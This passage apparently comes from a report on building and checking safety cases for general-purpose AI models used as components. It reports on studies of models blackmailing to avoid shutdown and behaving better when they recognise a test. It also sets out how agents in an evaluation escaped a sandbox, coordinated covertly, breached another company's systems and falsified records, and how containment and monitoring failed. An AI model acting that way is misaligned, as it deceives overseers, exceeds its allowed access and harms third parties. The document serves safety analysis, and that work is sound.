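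Developers also tend to tie their results to a period. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a rule in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will stay below the full threshold. That may be a reasonable way for Google to schedule its tests, but an integrator needs a result for the version it has installed. The 61508 Association similarly tells buyers to check that a certificate matches their hardware and software versions.

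A developer could fill in several rows of the Association's checklist today, including the version, the intended uses, the restrictions and an address for reporting faults. Failure rates would be harder to state because a language model's behaviour depends so much on the request. Wide ranges for particular kinds of task would be more honest and useful than a single figure.

### The electric motor

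McDermid and colleagues are sceptical about analysing parts out of context, partly because one of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or only one or two motors driving the rear wheels. The supplier had to consider every layout, which was more complex than analysing one actual car. For example, the driver loses power if the only motor fails, but the car may pull to one side if one of two rear motors fails. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes further difficulties in applying the concept along a supply chain from chip companies to carmakers.

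A motor can be installed in a car in only a few layouts, but nobody can list all the ways companies will use a language model. A supplier can reduce the work by narrowing its conditions, for example to cars with one rear motor, but then fewer customers can use its safety case. The wheel-loader component was relatively easy to cover because it went into only two machines, both from one product line. A model developer might do better with several component cases, each for a common type of use such as coding or summarising documents, than with one for everything. Unusual uses would still be uncovered, but their integrators would at least know that.

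A true inability argument is the most useful claim to make about a model as a component, because it needs no conditions about oversight and every customer could rely on it. It is also becoming the hardest to make. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. An alignment argument that the model's goals make harm impossible in any deployment would serve customers equally well, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. The remaining claims depend on controls, many of which belong to the integrator, so the list of conditions is likely to grow as models improve.

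A developer that runs the model on its own servers could take back some of this burden by including its filters and monitoring in the component. The guarantee would then cover the model and those safeguards together, on condition that customers use the developer's service. Developers that publish a model's weights cannot offer this guarantee.

### Conditions that nobody can check

A claim of the form "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false. A developer could therefore protect itself by setting conditions so strict that no product meets them, such as requiring an expert to verify every output independently, but the resulting claim would be useless. The 61508 Association describes the same trick in certificates, where the small print can cancel an impressive headline claim.

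Vague conditions cause more trouble because an integrator may wrongly believe that it meets them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example of a clear condition, in which engineers develop an image classifier on the assumption that people will use it only in good light. The guidance asks them to record the assumption, monitor it while the system runs, which a light sensor can do, and plan for what happens when it fails. A language-model developer might instead require requests to resemble those in its tests. No sensor measures that resemblance, and a customer who hasn't seen the tests cannot judge it.

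The RobotCorp team's reason for dropping DeepMind's assumption about oversight suggests that each condition should name something the integrator can measure or do, such as "typed letters of up to ten pages". If a developer cannot phrase a condition that way, it should state the underlying doubt in its own half of the argument, as a limit on what it guarantees.

### Joining upstream and downstream work

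McDermid and colleagues compare evaluations of general-purpose models to the analysis of a safety element out of context, since both examine a part without knowing its final use. They want these evaluations to produce information that engineers can use later, when they analyse a product in its setting.

They propose to build on the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which engineers apply a set of guidewords to each flow in a system and ask what would happen. Four common ones suit the discharge letters:

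| Guideword | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Omission | Leave out a medicine |
| Commission | List a medicine that the patient does not take |
| Too much | Turn a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg |
| Other than | Substitute a medicine with a similar name |

The hospital can draw up this table without the developer, but it cannot easily tell which errors are likely or why. Upstream research has identified general causes of failure, which McDermid and colleagues call "deviation classes". One is distributional shift, in which the inputs differ from those the model learned from. Another is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The integrator would ask how each could appear in its product.

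Their example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. Engineers would ask whether the change could lead the car to choose an unsafe path, and then ask more specific questions. Do the road signs differ? Do signs that look the same have the same meaning, and are they the same size, so that the car can recognise them from the same distance? The hospital might similarly ask whether a model that learned mostly from American letters would recognise paracetamol and acetaminophen as the same drug.

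McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. Engineers can define deviations for a conventional system because its purpose is narrow, but a general-purpose model has no narrow purpose. The hospital avoids this problem by choosing a specific task, since a list either matches the letter or it doesn't. The developer works before a task is chosen, so it can only suggest kinds of deviation to look for. McDermid and colleagues also think manual analysis could not keep up with the number of applications and the pace of change, so they want tools that inject simulated deviations into a model and let engineers observe the effects.

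The developer's information could also show where protections are less independent than they seem. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data probably share limitations, as may two versions of one model. If the hospital used a second copy of the model to check the lists, that copy might miss the same medicines. An integrator can avoid this only if it knows what its suppliers' models have in common, and companies seldom know much about the training data of a model they buy.

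Some upstream concerns fall outside any product's analysis. If thieves copied a model's weights, the effects could reach far beyond the hospital's tool, and no single integrator could deal with them.

The component approach also needs an integrator. McDermid and colleagues point out that people can use a general-purpose model directly, without a company adapting it to a purpose. If they use the developer's chat app, the developer is also the integrator and has to write both halves of the argument. If they download the model and run it themselves, the developer can still publish its conditions of use, but nobody has to show that those conditions hold.

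## Whether findings from one context hold in another

An integrator that accepts a developer's component safety case relies on tests that the developer ran elsewhere. A hospital that uses a model to read discharge letters, for example, assumes that the developer's figure of one omission in 200 letters holds for its own letters. A developer who argues from a threat model generalizes further, from a set of test tasks to every setting in which people might use the model. Both inferences are sound only if test results from one setting hold in others.

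### What 3,000 clean uses show

Suppose testers watch 3,000 uses of a model and see no failures. If the model fails in a fraction f of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

For small f, the left side is close to e^(−3000f). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, f is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

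Suppose that only 30 of those uses, or 1 per cent, were in hospitals. Thirty uses without a failure give a bound of 3/30, or 10 per cent (9.5 per cent without the shortcut), and the overall result does not tighten it. A model that failed in one hospital use in ten and nowhere else would have an overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent, equal to the bound from the full test. If hospitals later made up half of all use, that model's overall failure rate would be 5 per cent, fifty times that bound.

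The factor of fifty is the growth in the hospitals' share, from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. In general, if testers saw n clean uses, and a setting's share of use goes from p in the test to q afterwards, the worst case is:

overall failure rate = (3/n) × (q/p)

The setting whose share grows most determines the bound. For a setting that was absent from the test, p is zero, so there is no bound.

The calculation assumes that the uses were independent and fairly represented the stated mix, that testers noticed every failure, and that the rate within each setting stays the same. The most important assumption here is that the testers know nothing about how the hospital rate relates to the others. If they could show that the model fails in hospitals at most three times as often as elsewhere, the same 3,000 uses would lower the upper bound on the failure rate in the new mix from 5 per cent to about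 0.2 per cent. Otherwise, they would need 3,000 failure-free uses in hospitals, and another 3,000 in each further setting.

Attackers make the worst case more likely because they choose the setting where the model's safeguards are weakest and make all their attempts there. A low average failure rate across settings therefore does little to support a threat-model argument. The argument needs evidence about the weakest setting, or a reason to think the model cannot do the harmful thing in any setting. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how closely results in different settings are related.

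### Scaffolds and tools

Changing the scaffold is about the smallest possible change of context, since the model and the task stay the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds ranked the same models on the same tasks. A score near 1 means the rankings were much the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results, the score was 0.852. On OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it was 0.151, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577. A buyer who chose the best-scoring model on OnlineMind2Web could easily choose a different one after a change of scaffold.

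A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. Two teams using different scaffolds might each report that a model solved 20 of 100 hacking puzzles, but not the same 20. This is a problem for inability arguments, which have to cover any scaffold an attacker might write. Testers would do better to run several scaffolds and count a puzzle as solved if the model solves it under any of them. The researchers recommend several scaffolds when the question is about the model, but say testers can treat the scaffold as part of the system when the question is about one deployed product.

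Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, looked at safety scores instead of ability. He gave six leading models four sets of questions, on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe answers, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons and uses simple tools for up to five rounds | −0.8 points |
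| Critic | A second copy of the model checks the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | −7.3 points |

The first two results suggest that test scores may carry over to a product, but the evidence is limited. The ReAct scaffold calls the model again only if the model uses a tool, which happened in only about a quarter of the recorded answers. In the rest, the "agent" was a single call with a longer prompt. The tools were a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that can edit files or send emails.

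Map-reduce lowered the scores because most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting a question up usually removed the answer options. The separate calls answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers back into a choice. Gringras found that format also affects scores by itself. Without the options, models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. He scored the two formats by different methods, so these gaps reflect the whole measurement procedure and don't show that the models became safer or less safe. The gaps still show that a published safety score may depend on a feature of the test that no product shares.

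The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. An integrator who knew only the average for those two models would expect almost no change. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration, and his results support RobotCorp's rule of retesting its coding agent with each new scaffold. However, he built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

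### One agent and many

Companies increasingly split a job among a team of agents that are copies of the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent, using five of Anthropic's models and about 30 runs for each arrangement. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. The final test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 of those 28, and treating those 27 and nobody else costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

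The team's manager split the program into eight modules for eight coders, who could not message one another. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh gaining views against spreading misinformation. The table shows how far the team's safety score fell below the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
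| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer cannot publish a correction factor, such as "expect teams to do 10 points worse", for integrators to apply to single-agent results. In terms of the hospital calculation, there is no stable link between the two settings. However, the two tasks' scores measure different things, so the sizes of their gaps are not directly comparable.

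Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Allowing for these three behaviours cut the single agent's advantage, pooled over the models, from about 24 points to about 4. The model reading the transcripts had each run's result in advance, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation fits the recommender less well, where it consistently accounts for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

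Neither code review between agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder with the authority to change any file. On the sepsis task it brought every model's team back to the single-agent range, but on the recommender it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. This is useful to people who treat the model as a component, because appointing a safety lead is a condition that an integrator can meet and an auditor can check. But if a developer's trustworthiness argument rests on tests of one agent at a time, it does not cover a customer who runs nine agents. All five models were Anthropic's, so these results may not hold for other companies' models.

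Srinivasan's agents all worked for one employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people and compete for resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. They compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that acted for everybody. Across 25 scenarios in which researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

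Behaviour also differed between team sizes. In Sonnet 5's teams, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop, but a test with four agents would have poorly predicted how teams of 16 behaved.

The clinic experiment shows that even a small difference in context can matter. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and their agents had to book them in before a deadline and rebook whoever they displaced. In some scenarios each patient gave all the important facts in one call, and in others over two to five calls. Teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 4 points less often than the coordinator when the facts came in one call, and 36 points less often when they came over several. For Opus 5 the gaps were 12 and 14 points. A safety case for "booking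 urgent appointments at this clinic" would cover both kinds of call without distinguishing them, so writing a separate case for each deployment solves the problem only if somebody knows which details matter.

Three instructions largely removed the difficulty. They told each agent not to refer an urgent patient to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. But Paliskara and colleagues found that different remedies worked in different environments. An integrator may also be unable to apply them, because other people own the other agents in a shared booking system. For example, a clinic can set rules for its own calendar, but it does not write the instructions for a patient's agent.

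### Conduct learned in chat

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, and for years they did this mostly in conversations. That training may not hold once a model acts through tools. Gringras cites earlier work in which leading models acting as agents complied surprisingly often with openly malicious tasks. Gringras also cites later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training did not prevent misalignment after models moved from chat to agentic settings.

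Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, a model could avoid a shutdown by threatening to expose an engineer's affair, and some models made the threat. These dilemmas test whether a model avoids wrongdoing that would help it reach a goal. This differs from refusing a user's harmful request, but both depend on training that the developer hopes will apply in every context.

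In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that nearly all of Claude 4's training for harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but left gaps when the model became an agent. They think that in those gaps the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a dilemma about research sabotage when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. Companies often give their assistants names of their own, so an integrator could weaken the effect of the model's training with a change that looks cosmetic.

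Kutasov and colleagues also provide the best evidence that good conduct can carry over from one context to another. They trained Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
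| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice chats in the last row involved no tools, and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test. They also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on audits left out of the training. In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65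 to 19 per cent.

These results count against the unqualified view that safety exists only in a context. If a disposition carries over from giving advice in a chat to resisting blackmail as an agent, it is reasonable to call it a property of the model. The results also show that test scores can mislead. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the dilemmas and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, a difference that the two models' blackmail scores did not reveal. A developer who offers such a score as evidence therefore needs to disclose whether it trained the model on similar cases.

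Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis about how far such training reaches. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results partly fit this view. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method produced narrow improvements, and they showed a better one working on a few dilemmas, mostly with small and medium-sized models. They say they cannot rule out that their tests miss situations in which Claude would take harmful action. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog have since tested frontier models in other simulated jobs and found new failures, including altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript.

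A developer can reasonably claim that some training improves a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it covers, but cannot yet tell integrators where the improvement stops. Integrators with unusual uses would need to know this.

### Further training by customers

Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it further too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists further training among the things that shift a model's risks, along with scaffolds and deployment context. The paper assumes this and does not test it.

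In experiments at Anthropic, training on 3 million tokens of advice chats cut misbehaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. A customer's data might plausibly change a model's behaviour substantially too, and customers do not choose their data for its moral effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the effect of training also depends on earlier training. They had models read documents about the developer's specification for their behaviour before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. A customer's training might likewise affect two models differently even if they behaved alike beforehand, and the customer cannot see the earlier training that causes the difference.

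Some evidence suggests that findings can hold in a new context. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, and grew. But that round used environments meant to teach harmless behaviour, so it had the same goal as the documents. A retailer that trains a model to close more sales would have a different goal. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

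On this evidence, a component safety case should stop applying once a customer retrains the model, until somebody repeats the tests. The problem is harder for an inability argument, which must cover in advance any training an attacker could afford. If the model's weights are public, the developer has no chance to repeat the tests after an attacker retrains it.

### When the model recognises a test

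Every experiment described so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, and more when it stated that the situation was real. Google found a similar pattern in its Gemini models.

A model's written remarks may not reveal every case in which it recognises a test, so Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried another method with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model worked. The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0 to 8 per cent, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research. Google DeepMind researchers use the same experiment as their motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because subtracting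 a pattern may disturb other parts of the model's processing. The zero was still too optimistic, and a safety case that quoted it would have understated the model's misalignment.

The earlier calculation can treat test recognition as a change in the mix of uses. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 95 per cent of tests. Only 150 of 3,000 clean tests then provide evidence about its conduct when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in those situations is 3/150, or 2 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the results cannot bound that rate, however many tests the developer runs.

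Developers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning to find out how often it recognizes a test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The number of times a model mentions a test is therefore only a minimum for how often it recognizes one, and this minimum is probably less informative with each generation.

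If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, this weakens trustworthiness arguments most, because they depend on how the model behaves when it detects no oversight. The problem affects an integrator's own tests as much as a developer's, so writing a separate case for each deployment gives no protection. Safeguards that work however the model behaves, such as RobotCorp's physical limits on its robots, are unaffected. Ordinary errors are probably less exposed, because there is no obvious reason for a model to process discharge letters more carefully during a test. The hospital could check this by adding letters with known answers to its daily workload, where the model would have little to distinguish them from real ones.

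## Whether the boundary holds once the system is running

Test results are useful only if the system stays in the setting that its safety case describes. An agent may gain access to systems that the case lists as out of reach. Suppliers, users and engineers may also change the system or its surroundings after the case is finished. The clearest example so far of a system acting outside its boundary came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

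### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox separate from the company's internal infrastructure and the public internet. OpenAI also intended the agents to have no contact with one another. However, they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

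| What OpenAI had placed out of reach | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Other agents | A message board that they improvised on the package server |
| The internet | Public websites, from July 8 |
| Other companies' systems | 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, some of its credentials and four private code repositories, as well as an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal |
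| OpenAI's own infrastructure | Administrator control of a research cluster, on July 19 |

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

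Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company already sold.

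METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal its solutions. Many of the tasks were impossible, so they had no solution to steal. The agents had already worked out the strings of text that counted as correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they didn't need to break into another company. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help other agents. According to OpenAI, some agents refused.

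METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it found mistakes in the agents' work. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the planned remedies, so readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for information on those points.

### The boundary as a claim

The safety case for the care-home robot could list the building as context because the robot would not move itself elsewhere. An agent that writes and runs code, however, can look for ways past its limits. The statement "The agents have no internet access" therefore describes what the engineers intended, and it needs to be justified in the safety case like any other claim.

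OpenAI had some evidence that its boundary would hold. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape. Passing such a test shows that the testers found no way out, which is weak evidence if the agents are better at finding one. ExploitGym was meant to measure how well the models could break into systems, so the safety of the test depended on the ability OpenAI was trying to measure. Developers can address this by designing containment for the most capable model they might plausibly be testing.

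The next table restates four assumptions about the test environment as checkable claims. The right-hand column gives examples of suitable evidence, not measures that OpenAI has adopted.

| Assumption | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | They reached it by way of the package server | Models at least as capable as those under test attack every permitted connection and fail |
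| The agents work separately | About 1,200 exchanged messages | Testers plant a note in each shared service and show that no other agent can read it |
| Staff would notice and stop a breach | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the tests went ahead in July | Drills measure the time from a staged breach to a halted run |
| The records show what the agents did | About 7 per cent of METR's transcripts contained falsified results | Reviewers compare the transcripts with logs on a machine that no agent can reach |

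The falsified results looked like small trials, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The finding still matters for any safety case that uses an agent's records as evidence, such as one that makes Apollo's proposed claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.

The system boundary can be wrong even if an agent never defeats a safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Three models then compromised the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts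 to find four models* reports that a later search found a fourth case, which dated from January and went undiscovered until August. The claim that the environment was offline had been false for months, and trying to open a web page from inside it would have exposed the error.

In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the written description of the agents' connections was accurate, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. But AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the agents against real people and organisations. An agent's boundary therefore has to cover what it is allowed to do as well as what it can reach, and each needs its own evidence.

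### The view that this was bad engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents did not need to contact a package server, because somebody outside the sandbox could have fetched the packages and left them in a read-only folder. He added that high-security testers commonly use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure" that used mundane techniques, but considers the agents' autonomy new.

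OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company already monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calls the testing "totally normal" and says the change is in the models' capability. But he too thinks OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

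The critics are probably right about July. Their remedy works best for tests, which a company can physically isolate. A customer's coding agent has to install packages, read web pages and change live code, so the company cannot isolate it. The agent's permitted connections are part of the product, and the boundary might fail at any of them.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from the environment and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The company plans to have its own models attack the boundary regularly, because "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once".

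### What a crossing does to a safety argument

A safety argument that depends on a particular context is no longer supported once the agent leaves that context. Its list of hazards covers only one setting, so it leaves out harm to the customers of a company that the agent was never supposed to contact. The protections may also be in the wrong place. RobotCorp's limits on its robots' force would not stop a coding agent from attacking another company's servers.

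An evaluation can also fall outside every context the developer has analysed. ExploitGym was neither a public release nor ordinary work by staff, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it used for either. A developer who writes separate arguments for each stage of a model's life needs one for testing, particularly for tests that turn safeguards off.

A threat-model argument based on inability holds up better, but the incident shows how testers might misjudge inability. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work separately, about one escapes on average. If any agent that finds a way out can share it, there is about a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) that all 1,200 can leave,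 which a test of single agents would not detect.

The incident also weakens the premise, in Google DeepMind's scheming case, that a model needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, yet the agents had internet access for eleven days before an alert on July 19 led the company to investigate and stop them. The harm was far below the reviewers' threshold for "severe", so the premise may still be true for larger harms.

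### Changes after the case is finished

The boundary an integrator has defined can stop holding even if the model never does anything unexpected. The hospital that uses a model to read discharge letters has set its software to run only a named version. That check won't detect a change if the supplier alters the model but keeps the name. If the supplier withdraws the version, the hospital has to switch to one it has not tested or stop using the tool.

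The supplier may also change the software around the model. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. An edit to those instructions could therefore affect behaviour more than a new version of the model. An integrator who uses the supplier's ready-made product may never learn of the edit, and one who builds on the model directly may not have the instructions at all.

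Users cause changes that are harder to notice. Doctors might start pasting referral letters into the hospital's tool. These letters pass every filter because they are typed, in English and under ten pages, but the developer measured its rate of one omission in 200 on discharge letters. An engineer might then connect the tool to the prescribing system so that staff don't have to copy the lists. If prescriptions now go through before the pharmacist has checked the list, the system no longer meets a condition of the safety case, even though nobody decided to drop it.

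### A trigger that ends a claim

A validity condition is a statement that must stay true for a claim to hold, such as "the tool uses this version of the model". A revalidation trigger is an event that requires people to stop relying on the claim until new evidence supports it. The event may be a date, such as the end of RobotCorp's three-month window, a change somebody makes, or something staff observe. Each trigger needs a person who will see it and has the authority to act.

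OpenAI's evaluation shows how such a rule might work. The claim could be that, while the evaluation runs, no agent can communicate with another agent or affect any system outside its sandbox, except by installing packages. One confirmed case of either would make the claim lapse for every workload that uses the same package server, until a person outside the evaluation team had accepted new evidence. That evidence would have to include a test in which models at least as capable as those being evaluated tried and failed to get out of the sandbox. The table applies this rule to the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

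| Date | What happened at OpenAI | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | End the claim and stop all work that depends on it |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Stop the run |
| July 5 and 6 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the package server, took it offline and blocked the known routes | Keep the claim closed and look for other routes |
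| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed | Resume only after the new attempt to get out had failed |
| July 8 | Agents built a new message board and reached the internet another way | |

Even if the rule had taken effect only on June 27, the claim would have ended two weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Blocking the known routes would not have restored the claim, because the claim was that no route existed. The trigger had to cover everything that shared the server, because the agents first used a message board during training, and a trigger that covered only the evaluation would have missed the warning in May.

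This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or its significance, so the May observation had not reached the people who needed it. A rule this strict would also have halted other research that used the server, perhaps for weeks, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to write a narrower one.

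OpenAI has since adopted something similar for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike the on-call decision in June, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The company also promises clearer rules about who may approve a restart, but it still needs to state what evidence is required to end a pause.

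A second case at OpenAI followed the sequence better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that earlier evaluations had not captured, so the old claim no longer held and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access under a new claim, OpenAI built evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

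### Dynamic safety cases

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before release and seldom revise it, because revising it by hand is slow and expensive. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a management system that updates the case partly automatically as the AI system changes. It uses two tools from work on self-driving cars. Checkable safety arguments let software test whether parts of the argument still match the current system. Safety performance indicators are measurements tied to particular claims, and a reading past a set threshold is evidence that the claim has failed. The paper demonstrates the approach on a template for offensive cyber capabilities, similar to the one by Goemans and colleagues.

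Later work uses the same idea, including the CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues and OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs.

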